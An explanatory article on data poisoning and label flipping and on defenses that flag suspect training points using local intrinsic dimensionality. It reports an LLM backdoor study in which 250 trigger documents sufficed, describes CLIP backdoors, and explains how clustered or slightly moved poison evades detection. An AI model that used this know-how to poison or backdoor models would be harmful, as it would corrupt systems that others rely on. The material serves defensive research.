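# Local intrinsic dimensionality as a defense against data poisoning and label flipping

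## Data poisoning, label flipping and local intrinsic dimensionality

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to make the resulting model perform worse or behave as the attacker wants. Label flipping is poisoning that changes only the labels of training points, not their features (the measurements that describe each point). Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is computed from the distances between a data point and its nearest neighbours. It is roughly the number of directions in which the data around that point spreads out. Since 2018, researchers, many of them at the University of Melbourne, have used LID to find training points that look mislabelled or poisoned and give them less weight in training.

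### How poison gets into a training set

Few organizations produce all of their own training data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a survey by Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), distinguishes outsiders who leave corrupted files on the web for a crawler to collect from those who can send samples straight to the collector, as anyone can with a chatbot or spam filter that learns from its users. Federated learning, in which many devices train on their own data and send model updates to a central server, gives each participant complete control over one slice of the training data. Weerasinghe (2019), in *Novel Defenses Against Data Poisoning in Adversarial Machine Learning*, a Melbourne doctoral thesis that contains several of the LID defenses, adds crowdsourcing marketplaces, where buyers cannot vouch for the people who supply the data, and honeypots, which are decoy computers that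 invite attacks in order to collect malware. Operators also retrain their models periodically because data drifts, and each round gives attackers another chance to add a little more poison.

The thesis uses electricity forecasting to show the possible harm. An attacker can cause blackouts by pushing a demand forecast too low, or overload the distribution system by pushing it too high.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a fixed number of poisoned documents remained effective even as they became a smaller share of the training data. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document held a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size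 learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. One hundred documents were not enough. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

That percentage is the poisoning rate, the share of the training set that the attacker controls, and it is far below the rates in the LID literature. One regression experiment in Weerasinghe's thesis, for example, poisons 16 percent of the training data. The settings also differ in other ways, since most LID defenses protect much smaller models against a general loss of accuracy. Still, the language-model result is a reason not to assume that a low poisoning rate is safe.

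### What the attacker changes, and to what end

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes label flipping in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning as a simple strategy that requires no knowledge of the model but may need a large percentage of poisoned samples to reduce overall accuracy. An attacker who can edit features has more options, because they can move a point anywhere the data format allows. In clean-label poisoning, the reverse of label flipping, the attacker controls the features and someone else assigns the label. For example, anyone can submit a file to a malware collection, and antivirus software then labels it.

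Flipping a point's label does not change the point's distance from any neighbour, so a distance-based defense that ignores labels cannot detect the flip.

Attacks also differ in purpose. NIST uses "availability" for poisoning that degrades a model on all inputs. In an early case from 2008, attackers filled spam with words that are common in legitimate email, so the spam filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to block real messages. Targeted poisoning changes the model's output on only a few chosen inputs. A backdoor is a hidden rule that links a trigger to an output the attacker chooses. In the first published example, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a target class. The trained classifier then assigned that class to any image with the patch.

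The first kind is the easiest to notice, because it shows up in ordinary accuracy figures, although by then the damage is done. A model with a backdoor can pass every standard test if none of the test inputs contains the trigger. (Weerasinghe's thesis uses the word "availability" more narrowly, for attacks that make a security system reject innocent inputs. NIST's usage is the one followed here.)

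### The attacker's problem in two levels

An attacker who wants the most damage for a given amount of poison has an awkward optimization problem, because the poison acts only through training. Call the clean training data C, the poison P, and a separate validation set V. Write L(D, θ) for the average error on a data set D of a model with parameters θ. The attacker's problem is then:

choose P to maximize L(V, θ(P)),

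where θ(P) is the θ that minimizes L(C ∪ P, θ).

In the first line, the attacker chooses P, anticipating how it will affect training. The second line is ordinary training, which the attacker does not control. Limits on P represent the attacker's budget, such as the number of points and the range of their feature values. In a targeted attack, the first line instead minimizes the error on one chosen input, measured against the wrong answer the attacker wants.

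In principle, the attacker must retrain the model for every candidate P. For simple models, the inner problem has an exact solution, so the attacker can instead calculate how that solution shifts as a poisoned point moves. Goldblum and colleagues trace this approach from a 2012 attack on support vector machines by Biggio and colleagues to later attacks on several forms of linear regression. The inner problem can't be solved exactly for neural networks, so in 2017 Muñoz-González and colleagues simulated a few steps of training and differentiated back through them. This used so much memory that they crafted one poisoned point at a time.

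Label flipping poses a different problem, because attackers cannot change a label in small steps. Even with only 1,000 labels, there are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 50 to flip, so attackers rely on rules of thumb or approximations.

Solving the two-level problem usually requires a white-box attack, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and settings. An attacker who knows less can build a substitute model, craft the poison against it and hope that the poison transfers to the real one. NIST's definition of white-box also covers attackers who know what defenses are in place, but an experimenter can give the attacker full knowledge of the model without revealing the defense. The inner line above then describes undefended training, so the poison is optimized against a different learner from the one actually under attack. An adaptive attacker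 puts the defended learner into the inner line instead.

### Two simple models, and how to weight their training points

Much of the work on LID defenses concerns two models that are older and simpler than neural networks. Ridge regression predicts a number from features x by the linear formula w·x + b. Training chooses w and b to minimize

(1/N) Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²,

where N is the number of training points, yᵢ is the true value for point i, and the last term discourages large coefficients. Squaring is what makes the model easy to poison: a point ten times as far from the fitted line as another adds a hundred times as much to the loss.

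A support vector machine (SVM) sorts points into two classes, labelled +1 and −1, according to which side of the surface w·x + b = 0 they fall on. Training looks for the surface with the widest margin between the classes, with a penalty for points inside the margin or on the wrong side. It minimizes ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ, where C is now a constant that sets the weight of the penalty and ξᵢ, the slack of point i, is the larger of zero and 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b). For example, a point with label +1 and w·x + b = 3 is on the correct side and outside the margin, so its slack is zero. Flipping its label to −1 raises the slack to 4, which training can reduce by moving the boundary toward the point. For curved boundaries, an SVM uses a kernel, a function that compares two points as if they lay in a space of higher dimension.

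The obvious remedy is to filter, that is, to find the suspicious points and delete them before training. One early method adds each point to the training set in turn and rejects it if accuracy falls. Weighting is gentler. Each training point gets a sample weight βᵢ between 0 and 1, and ridge regression then minimizes

(1/N) Σ βᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖².

*Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks* (Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues, 2020) uses this form. The SVM counterpart multiplies each point's slack by that point's weight. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues, 2020) does this, with weights that depend on how typical each point's LID is of clean data. Filtering is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1.

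Suppose a model predicts a single constant, nine clean points have the value 0.2, and an attacker adds a tenth with the value 1.0. Plain least squares gives 0.28. Deleting the poisoned point gives 0.2, and keeping it at a weight of 0.1 gives about 0.21. The main reason to weight points instead of deleting them is that the defender will misjudge some of them. LID values of clean and poisoned points overlap in real data, as the regression paper acknowledges, so any fixed cut-off will remove some clean points and keep some poisoned ones. Giving a clean point a low weight loses less information than deleting it. However, poisoned points with small weights still affect the prediction, and ten of them at a weight of 0.1 have as much influence as one at full weight.

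The weights are harder to obtain. Some defenses learn them from examples of known poison, which a real defender may not have. A black-box defense works without such examples and assumes the defender does not know how the attacker made the poison or which points contain it. NIST defines terms such as "black-box" only for attackers, but *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations* (Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues, 2021) applies the term to an LID defense for nonlinear regression.

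### Measuring dimension around a single point

LID starts from a fact of elementary geometry. Double the radius of a disc and its area grows fourfold; double the radius of a ball and its volume grows eightfold. In m dimensions volume grows as the m-th power of the radius, so two concentric balls with radii r₁ and r₂ and volumes V₁ and V₂ are enough to recover the dimension:

m = ln(V₂/V₁) / ln(r₂/r₁).

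For the disc this is ln 4 / ln 2, or 2.

A data set has no volume, but it does have points to count. Let F(r) be the probability that a randomly drawn data point lies within distance r of the point of interest, and put F in place of V. Compare the radius r with a slightly larger one, (1 + ε)r. As ε shrinks toward zero, the ratio of logarithms tends to

LID(r) = r F′(r) / F(r),

where F′ is the slope of F. The LID of the point itself is the limit of this expression as r goes to zero. If data is spread evenly over a flat m-dimensional surface, F(r) is proportional to rᵐ and the expression equals m exactly. A LID of 2 means that widening a small radius by 1 percent takes in about 2 percent more data. Real data is seldom so regular, and LID values are usually not whole numbers.

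LID depends on how the distances from a point to its neighbours are distributed, so two points in equally crowded neighbourhoods can have different LIDs. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with two points that match on three common density measures. Both have 50 neighbours within the same radius, the same mean distance to those neighbours (0.19) and the same kernel density, a smoothed count of nearby data. Yet one has an estimated LID of 1.53 and the other 4.36.

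Nobody knows F in practice, so LID has to come from a sample. Amsaleg, Chelly and colleagues, in *Estimating Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, a conference paper from 2015, derived the estimate that almost all the later defenses use. They assume that close to the point F follows a power law with exponent m, an assumption that extreme value theory (the statistics of unusually small or large values) supports under broad conditions. The value of m that makes the observed distances most probable is the maximum likelihood estimate. For the k nearest neighbours at distances r₁ to r_k, with r_k the largest, it is

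LID ≈ −1 / [(1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ/r_k)].

If four neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, dividing by the largest gives 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, whose natural logarithms are about −1.386, −0.693, −0.288 and 0. Their mean is −0.592, and dividing minus one by that mean gives an estimated local intrinsic dimensionality of about 1.7. If the distances were 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, the estimate would be about 8.5, because neighbours in a high-dimensional space bunch near the outer edge. Multiplying all the distances by ten changes neither estimate.

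The first result also shows how rough the estimate can be. One would expect evenly spaced distances along a line, where the true value is 1. Part of the excess comes from the farthest neighbour, whose logarithm is always zero; leaving it out of the mean would give about 1.3. With 20 evenly spaced neighbours the standard formula gives 1.14, and with 100 it gives 1.03. Chance adds further error. Amsaleg and colleagues showed that the variance of the estimate is about LID² divided by k when k is large, so the typical error is some 22 percent for 20 neighbours and 10 percent for 100. But k cannot be too large, because distant neighbours no longer describe the point's surroundings.

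The size of the subsample matters for the same reason. Finding the neighbours of every point in a large data set is slow, so researchers often search within a random batch. The 20 nearest neighbours are the closest 0.04 percent of 50,000 points, but they are the closest fifth of a batch of 100, which is too large a share to be very local. Ma and colleagues used batches of 100 with k set to 20 or 30, and acknowledged that the estimator is unstable on such small samples. Batches of 1,000 improved their results. LID values from experiments with different settings are therefore not directly comparable, and a defender has to compute the values for suspect and clean points in the same way.

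### From similarity search to training data

Statisticians were estimating dimension from the distances between neighbours long before the idea was applied to security. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* (Levina and Bickel, 2004) applies maximum likelihood to the distances between close neighbours to estimate the dimension of a whole data set. Researchers in similarity search, the problem of finding the stored items most like a given query, needed a separate estimate for each location. A query is difficult when the number of candidates rises steeply with distance, because near and far items are then hard to tell apart. The researchers used local dimension to measure this difficulty and to decide when a search could stop early. Michael Houle gave local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) its present definition, as a property of a continuous distribution of distances, and Amsaleg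 and colleagues, including Houle, developed the estimators. By then, researchers had also used local dimension to detect outliers.

LID was applied to security in 2018, when Ma and colleagues, again with Houle, computed it inside neural networks to detect adversarial examples, which are test inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. Attackers later got past that detector. Also in 2018, another group led by Ma applied LID to training. They tracked it while a neural network learned from partly wrong labels, and adjusted the loss as the dimension changed. At the end of 2019, Weerasinghe's thesis used LID to defend SVMs and linear regression against deliberate poisoning. The university and the defense company Northrop Grumman funded the work. The defense for nonlinear regression followed in 2021.

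In September 2021, after most of these defenses had been published, Weerasinghe and colleagues observed that earlier work had often used LID without fully explaining why it should detect tampering. They derived bounds that relate a point's LID to how far an attacker has moved it.

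## Theory: when a poisoned point has an unusual local dimension

LID-based defenses rely on a geometric argument. Clean data fills only a thin part of its feature space, and an attack moves a point out of that part. The point's distances to its neighbours are then nearly equal, which raises its estimated LID. Ma and colleagues made this argument for adversarial examples, not for poisoned training data. It works for a single point that has moved a long way, but it can fail for small moves, for poisoned points that sit close together, and for flipped labels.

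### From a moved point to a higher estimate

Clean data usually has fewer dimensions than features. One data set in the linear regression experiments of Weerasinghe and colleagues describes houses by 274 features. Features such as floor area and number of rooms tend to rise together, so real houses fill only a small part of the 274-dimensional space. An attacker who edits features freely has many more ways to leave that part than to stay in it. When data has few features, there are fewer ways to leave. In an electrical-grid data set with 12 features, the LID values of clean and poisoned points overlapped heavily, perhaps because most of the 12 features matter.

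The argument also assumes that attackers use the extra directions. A gradient-based attack moves a point in whichever direction most increases the model's error, even if that takes the point away from the clean data. Ma and colleagues reason that an attacker who can change every coordinate will very likely leave the point close to the clean data but slightly off it.

A flat sheet of clean data gives a simple example of the effect on the distances. A point lies at height h above the sheet, and four neighbours lie on the sheet at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 from the spot directly below the point. By Pythagoras, a neighbour at distance d from that spot is √(d² + h²) from the point.

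| Height above the sheet | Distances to the four neighbours | Estimated LID |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 2.00, 3.00, 4.00 | 1.69 |
| 0.1 | 1.00, 2.00, 3.00, 4.00 | 1.69 |
| 1 | 1.41, 2.24, 3.16, 4.12 | 2.05 |
| 4 | 4.12, 4.47, 5.00, 5.66 | 5.93 |
| 10 | 10.05, 10.20, 10.44, 10.77 | 25.8 |

The height adds the same amount to every squared distance. As the height grows, the ratio of each distance to the largest one approaches 1, the logarithms approach zero, and the estimate rises. The sheet has not changed, so the 25.8 in the last row comes from the point's distance from the data, not from 26 real directions of variation.

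Ma and colleagues give another reason to expect high estimates. The neighbours of an altered input probably come from several surfaces, such as those of two different classes, and together these span more dimensions than any one surface does. Outliers in general also tend to have high LID, according to an earlier finding cited in *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection* (Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues, 2024).

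### Bounds on the LID of a moved point

In 2021 Weerasinghe and colleagues turned the argument into a theorem about three points. Let a be a clean point, b the place to which the attacker moves it, and c another clean point that serves as a reference. Write x for the distance from a to c and y for the distance from b to c. The move has length δx, so δ measures it as a multiple of x. F_b(r) is the share of the data within distance r of b. If δx is smaller than y, then

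ln[F_b(y) / F_b(δx)] / ln(y/(δx) + η) ≤ LID(b) ≤ ln[F_b(y) / F_b(δx)] / ln(y/(δx) − η),

where η is a small positive number.

Without η, both sides are the two-ball formula for dimension, with F_b in place of volume. The larger ball around b reaches c, and the smaller one reaches a. The η allows for a possible change in local dimension between the two radii. The proof starts from Houle's theorem that F_b(y)/F_b(δx) equals y/(δx) raised to the power LID(b), times a correction factor. The correction depends on how much LID(r) differs from its limiting value between the two distances. If the difference stays below η, taking logarithms and bounding the correction gives the two inequalities.

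Suppose δx is 2, y is 4 and η is 0.1. If 2 percent of the data lies within the smaller distance of b and 8 percent within the larger, LID(b) is between 1.87 and 2.16. If b is in an emptier spot, with only 0.1 percent of the data within the smaller distance but still 8 percent within the larger, LID(b) is between 5.9 and 6.8.

The theorem needs a large data set and several smoothness conditions, two of which limit what it proves about attacks. First, F_b must be positive at every distance just above zero, which means that data can occur arbitrarily close to b. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a point in a true gap, the clearest kind of outlier. Second, the local dimension must be nearly constant out to both distances, and a long move may violate this condition. Weerasinghe and colleagues say their experiments suggest that the conditions often hold in practice.

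They also conclude from the bounds that LID rises with the size of the move, δ, but this holds only if a longer move takes the point somewhere emptier, which the theorem does not establish. A larger δ shrinks the denominators, but it also shrinks the numerators, because the smaller ball grows and takes in more data. If data fills a plane evenly and the attacker moves a point within the plane, the two effects cancel and LID(b) is 2 for any δ.

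A further theorem accounts for the direction in which the attacker moves the point. When the point moves away from c, y is larger than x, and the theorem raises the lower bound by replacing y/(δx) with the smaller number 1/δ. The paper calls this higher bound the theorem's most important result, but as printed in 2021 it is false in some cases. For example, suppose the data fills a five-dimensional region evenly, x is 2, and the attacker moves the point 1 unit directly away from c, so that y is 3. With η at 0.1, the new lower bound on LID(b) is above 7.4, although LID is 5 throughout the region. The original bounds are 4.9 and 5.2, which are correct.

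The experiments support the link between distance and LID more directly. Weerasinghe and colleagues drew samples of 1,000 or 5,000 images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They moved 50 images from each data set in the direction given by a gradient-based attack. The reference point was the neighbour halfway down the list of the k nearest, with k set to 100 or 1,000. The estimated LID and both bounds rose as δ increased to 2.5, though the bounds were numerically unstable near δ = 0. Only 5.56 percent of the moves on MNIST and 0.65 percent on CIFAR-10 went toward the reference point, which fits the assumption that gradient attacks lead away from clean data.

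However, 2.5 times the distance to the 50th or 500th nearest neighbour is a very long move, and the paper acknowledges that real attackers keep their changes smaller to avoid detection. The direction of the move also came from a 2015 method for fooling an already trained model, so the experiment did not solve the two-level problem that a poisoner faces.

Results on test-time attacks suggest that stronger alterations are not always easier to detect. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) trained detectors that measure LID inside a network's layers, using examples from attacks with different confidence settings. Confidence is the margin by which the network must score the wrong class above the others, and a wider margin generally takes a larger alteration. For one standard attack on CIFAR-10, detection fell from 89 percent at the lowest confidence to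 40 percent at the highest, even though each detector had trained on the same attack at the same confidence. When Lu and colleagues crafted the examples on a different network, detection ranged from 1 to 18 percent. Detection may fall as confidence rises because a strong alteration moves an input close to genuine examples of the wrong class, where it is no longer isolated.

### Small moves

In the earlier example, lifting the point 0.1 above the sheet changes its estimated local dimension from 1.690 to 1.694. This change is far smaller than the estimate's typical error, even with 100 neighbours, so no defender could detect it.

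Poisoned points close to clean data are harder to detect, so attackers have a reason to keep their moves small. *Closing the BIG-LID*, by Weerasinghe, Abraham and colleagues, therefore limits the attacker in its nonlinear regression experiments. The attacker starts from randomly chosen clean points and may change each value by at most a fixed amount ε. But the size of a move depends on the total distance, and many slight changes add up. With 274 features, an ε of 0.1 still allows a point to move a Euclidean distance of about 1.7.

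The change in LID also depends on the direction in which the attacker moves a point. Weerasinghe and colleagues point out that an attacker can choose a direction in which LID barely changes or even falls. Moving a point toward an existing clean point lowers LID. If the nearest of the four neighbours is 0.1 away and the others are still at 2, 3 and 4, the estimate drops from 1.69 to 0.86.

High LID is not a sure sign of tampering either, since LID varies among clean points too. Amsaleg and others reported in 2020 that points with high LID are more vulnerable to small perturbations, so some of the points that are easiest to attack may look suspicious before anyone tampers with them.

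### Poisoned points that sit together

The bounds describe one moved point, but a poisoner usually adds many, and these can be one another's neighbours. For example, a poisoned outlier whose four nearest neighbours are clean points at distances 10, 10.5, 11 and 12 has a very high estimated LID, about 9.9. If the poisoner adds two more points beside it, so that its four nearest neighbours are at 0.1, 0.2, 10 and 10.5, the estimate becomes very low, about 0.46, even though the outlier is as far from the clean data as before.

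The two close neighbours cause this because their distances are tiny fractions of the largest one, and the logarithms of tiny fractions are large negative numbers. In general, if m of the k neighbours lie within distance s and the farthest is at distance R, the estimate cannot exceed

k / (m ln(R/s)).

With k at 20, a single neighbour 100 times closer than the farthest one is enough to hold the estimate to 4.3 or less.

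A larger k weakens the effect. With the two poisoned neighbours still at 0.1 and 0.2 and the rest spread evenly between 10 and 12, the estimate is 1.9 for k = 20 and 5.7 for k = 100. Without the poisoned neighbours, it would be about 11 in both cases. If all k neighbours are poisoned, the estimate depends only on the ratios of their distances, so four at 0.1, 0.105, 0.11 and 0.12 bring it back to 9.9.

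Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, measured a reversal of this kind. They planted backdoors in CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, and computed each training image's LID from the trained model's internal representations. They drew the neighbours from random batches of 2,048 image-caption pairs, with k set to 16. In the table, the middle column is the poisoning rate multiplied by the batch size, and the last column is the probability that a poisoned image has a higher LID than a clean one, so 50 percent is chance.

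| Poisoning rate | Other poisoned images expected in a batch | Probability that the poisoned image has the higher LID |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 99.29% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 69.82% |
| 1% | 20 | 0.29% |
| 5% | 102 | 0.01% |
| 10% | 205 | 1.18% |

At the lowest rate, a poisoned image usually has no other poisoned image in its batch, and high LID identifies it almost perfectly. At 1 percent, the batch has enough poisoned images to supply most or all of its 16 neighbours, and nearly every poisoned image has a lower LID than the clean ones. Raising k to 256 at the 10 percent rate did not make high LID identify poisoned images again, and the probability was 0.00 percent.

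Huang and colleagues' results for attacks with several triggers fit the same explanation. With one type of image network and a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent, the probability was between 43 and 70 percent for six single-trigger attacks. It was 95 and 97 percent for two attacks that divided the poison among three triggers. Splitting the poison leaves each poisoned image with fewer close neighbors, which should keep its LID high.

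CLIP's training may make poisoned images cluster unusually strongly, because the model learns to place images with similar content near each other and the poisoned images share the trigger. A table of house prices goes through no such training, so how much its poisoned points cluster depends on where the attack places them.

A defender could treat both very high and very low LID as suspicious. Anderberg and colleagues note that an abnormal concentration of data at a point is also an anomaly, although their detector looks only for sparse surroundings. But a two-sided rule would flag more clean points. It would also miss some poisoned clusters, because the LID estimate falls from high to low as the number of poisoned neighbours grows, passing through the range of ordinary clean values.

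### Opposite signs in two regression defenses

The Melbourne researchers' two main regression defenses treat different LID values as suspicious. BIG-LID, for nonlinear regression, looks for high LID among the training points that most influence the model's error. N-LID, for linear regression, divides the mean LID of a point's neighbours by the point's own LID and gives the least weight to points with the largest ratios, which are those whose LID is low relative to their neighbours'. In one example from the linear regression experiments, a poisoned point has an N-LID of 2.89, so its neighbours' mean LID is almost three times its own.

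Weerasinghe and colleagues compare N-LID to the local outlier factor, a standard measure that divides the density around a point's neighbours by the density around the point. The density around an isolated point is low, so its outlier factor is large. But its LID should be high, so replacing density with LID makes the ratio small.

Suppose that the clean points in the previous examples have a LID of 5. The lone outlier, with a LID of 9.9, then has an N-LID of about 0.5, and the defense would treat it as especially trustworthy. For the outlier with two poisoned companions, assume that all three poisoned points have a LID of 0.46. Its four neighbours, two poisoned and two clean, have a mean LID of 2.7, so its N-LID is about 5.9 and the defense would treat it as highly suspicious. If all four neighbours were poisoned points with similar LIDs, its N-LID would fall to about 1.

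Clustering could explain why each defense worked in its own experiments. In the linear regression experiments, the attacker first replaces each chosen point's true value y (on a scale from 0 to 1) with 1 − y, or sets it to 0 or 1, then moves the point to increase the model's error. Up to 20 percent of the training data is poisoned, which for the house data is well over 100 points, more than k, which is between 10 and 99. Poisoned points that move far in similar directions may cluster, which would give them low LID. In the BIG-LID experiments, at most 10 percent of the data is poisoned, and the limit ε keeps each poisoned point near a random clean starting point, which should keep the poisoned points scattered and their LID high.

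This explanation is untested, because neither paper reports how many of a poisoned point's neighbours are also poisoned. The experiments also differ in their models and data sets, any of which could contribute. For instance, pushing the y values to exactly 0 or 1 removes one direction in which the poisoned points can vary, which alone might lower their LID.

### Why a label flip leaves ordinary LID unchanged

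A flipped label changes no distances, so ordinary LID stays the same. The flip becomes visible if the defender separates the neighbours by label.

Suppose a point in class A has four class A neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, while the nearest points of class B are at 10, 10.5, 11 and 12. Its LID is 1.7 among points with its own label and 9.9 among points with the other label. If an attacker relabels it as B, the two values swap, and the ratio of same-label to other-label LID rises from 0.17 to 5.9. Weerasinghe and colleagues call this ratio cross-class LID and use it to defend support vector machines.

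Flipped points can hide one another, as clustered poison does. Suppose the attacker also flips the neighbours at 1 and 2, and the next class A points are at 5 and 6. The nearest points with the original point's new label are now at 1, 2, 10 and 10.5, which gives a LID of about 1.0. The nearest points with the other label are at 3, 4, 5 and 6, which gives 3.1. The ratio is 0.32, much closer to its value before any flip. Weerasinghe and colleagues suspect that something similar happened in their experiments when the attacker flipped 30 percent of the labels. They think a flipped point's random batch is more likely at that rate to contain other flipped points with the same label, which distort its estimate.

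Regression is different because the label is a number that a defender can treat as one more coordinate, as the analysis behind BIG-LID does. Changing the label then moves the point and can alter its LID, but the change may be hard to detect when there are hundreds of other coordinates.

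## Support vector machine experiments: weights learned from known poison

K-LID-SVM is a support vector machine that gives less weight to training points with a suspicious cross-class LID. It was described in Weerasinghe's 2019 thesis and in a preprint that Weerasinghe and colleagues released in August 2020. The defender sets the weights by comparing the distribution of cross-class LID among clean points with the distribution among poisoned points. In the experiments, the defender knew both distributions because the experimenters had poisoned the data themselves. A real defender would have to get them some other way.

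### From cross-class LID to a weight

For each training point, the defender divides the point's LID among points with the same label (in-class LID) by its LID among points with the other label (out-class LID). Flipping the label in the earlier example raised this cross-class ratio from 0.17 to nearly 6. Many real points have ratios between these values, so the defender needs a rule that turns each ratio into a weight. K-LID-SVM learns a separate rule for each label in five steps.

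1. The defender computes the cross-class LID of every training point, using a distance based on a kernel. The neighbours come from random batches of 100 points, with k between 10 and 99.
2. From the values for clean points, the defender estimates a smooth density curve p_clean, and from the values for poisoned points a second curve, p_poison. Each curve is a sum of small bell curves, one for each observed value.
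3. For a point with value z, the defender calculates the likelihood ratio p_clean(z)/p_poison(z). A ratio of 6 means that the value is six times as common among clean points as among poisoned ones.
4. The defender caps very large ratios and rescales the rest to lie between 0.1 and 1.
5. The defender fits a smooth curve to the rescaled ratios and reads each point's weight from it:

β(z) = 0.55 − 0.45 tanh(az − b).

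Tanh runs from −1 to 1, so the weight runs from 1 down to 0.1, and the fitted parameters a and b set where and how steeply it falls. With a = 2 and b = 4, points with values of 1, 2 and 3 get weights of 0.98, 0.55 and 0.12. Weerasinghe and colleagues set the minimum at 0.1 because an SVM ignores a point with zero weight. They cap weights at 1 because the two density curves overlap, and a higher cap might give some poisoned points extra influence.

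SVM training gives each point a multiplier between 0 and C, which measures how strongly the point influences the boundary. A weight of β lowers the maximum multiplier from C to Cβ, so a flipped point with a weight of 0.1 can have at most a tenth of the influence an unweighted point can have.

The rule has two weaknesses even when both density curves are accurate. First, because tanh only rises, the weight can only rise or only fall as cross-class LID grows. Flipped points that lower one another's cross-class LID into the ordinary range therefore keep ordinary weights. Second, the likelihood ratio doesn't account for how rare poison is. If 5 percent of the points are poisoned, a point with a likelihood ratio of 1 still has a 95 percent chance of being clean, yet it may get a low weight, depending on the cap in step 4.

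### What the kernel distance changes

Cross-class LID works best when the two classes occupy different regions, and in many data sets they interleave. SVMs handle such data with a kernel, and Weerasinghe and colleagues use one for the distances too. Their kernel is the common radial basis function (RBF) kernel. For two points at ordinary distance d it is

K = exp(−γd²),

which is 1 for identical points and falls toward 0 as they move apart. A large γ makes it fall quickly. The defender replaces d with

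t = 1/K − 1 = exp(γd²) − 1

and puts t into the usual LID formula. The result is K-LID.

The defender tries many values of γ and keeps the one for which the cross-class K-LID distributions of clean and poisoned points differ most, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This γ is separate from the one in the SVM's kernel.

The new distance does not change which points are neighbours, or their order, because t grows whenever d grows. It changes only the ratios between distances. A theorem in the preprint relates the two quantities at a distance Δ:

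LID = [2γΔ² exp(γΔ²) / (exp(γΔ²) − 1)] × K-LID.

As Δ shrinks to zero, the factor in brackets tends to 2, so K-LID tends to half of LID. This half cancels when the defender divides in-class K-LID by out-class K-LID, so the cross-class ratio is the same as with LID. Any benefit from the kernel must therefore come from neighbourhoods of finite size, where the factor is larger than 2. The factor is about 3.2 when γΔ² is 1 and about 10 when γΔ² is 5. The experiments use wide neighbourhoods, since even 10 neighbours are a tenth of a batch of 100.

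A wide neighbourhood can also make matters worse. The table applies different distances to the earlier example, where class A neighbours are at 1, 2, 3 and 4 and class B neighbours are at 10, 10.5, 11 and 12.

| Distance | Cross-class ratio, correct label | Cross-class ratio, flipped label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distance d | 0.17 | 5.9 |
| 1/K − 1, with γ = 0.01 | 0.29 | 3.5 |
| 1/K − 1, with γ = 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
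| √(2 − 2K), with γ = 0.01 | 0.09 | 11 |

The kernel distance brings the two ratios closer together when γ is 0.01 and reverses them when γ is 0.1, giving the flipped point the lower ratio. This happens because the exponential stretches the four far distances so much that the largest is about 80 times the smallest, which gives the far class a very low K-LID. A defender with examples of poison can handle such a reversal by fitting a weight that rises with K-LID instead of falling, but without examples the defender would not know whether to distrust high or low values.

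The last row uses the true distance between two points in the space that the RBF kernel represents. This distance can be calculated from the kernel alone. Its square is K(x, x) + K(x′, x′) − 2K(x, x′), which for an RBF kernel equals 2 − 2K(x, x′). Weerasinghe and colleagues say that LID can't be calculated in that space with Euclidean distance because the points' coordinates are not available, but the formula doesn't need them. In this example, the kernel distance separates the two cases better than ordinary distance does. It may do worse on real data, because it can never exceed √2 and distant neighbours soon look equally far away. Weerasinghe and colleagues did not test it.

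Weerasinghe and colleagues compared K-LID with plain LID on MNIST and on a data set called Acoustic, and K-LID gave lower error on average. On Acoustic, plain LID was sometimes worse than no defense, which they attribute to interleaved classes. When the density curves for clean and poisoned points overlap heavily, almost every point gets the same low weight, which is equivalent to training an ordinary SVM with a badly chosen C.

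K-LID has an adjustable γ that plain LID lacks, and the defender tuned it on known poison. Some of K-LID's improvement over plain LID may therefore come from the tuning and not from the kernel itself.

### Data, attacks and rival defenses

Weerasinghe and colleagues ran the experiments on six two-class data sets. They trained on 1,500 images from MNIST, 500 points each from Acoustic, Seismic, Ijcnn1 and Splice, and 364 points from OMNeT, which comes from a simulated radio network. The training sets were small because the attacks take too much computation on larger ones. The poisoning rate ranged from 0 to 30 percent, and the reported error rates are averages over that range, including the runs without poison.

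Five attacks flip labels:

- **Random** flips labels chosen by chance.
- **Nearest** flips the points closest to the boundary of an SVM trained on clean data.
- **Farfirst** flips the points farthest from that boundary.
- **Alfa** searches for the set of flips that most increases the classifier's error.
- **Alfa-tilt** searches for the flips that most tilt the boundary, as a substitute for measuring error.

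The Alfa attack, introduced in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, 2012), searches for the most damaging label flips within a fixed budget. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2014) uses heuristics to keep the search manageable. The attacker in these tests knows the training data and the SVM's settings but never accounts for the K-LID weights.

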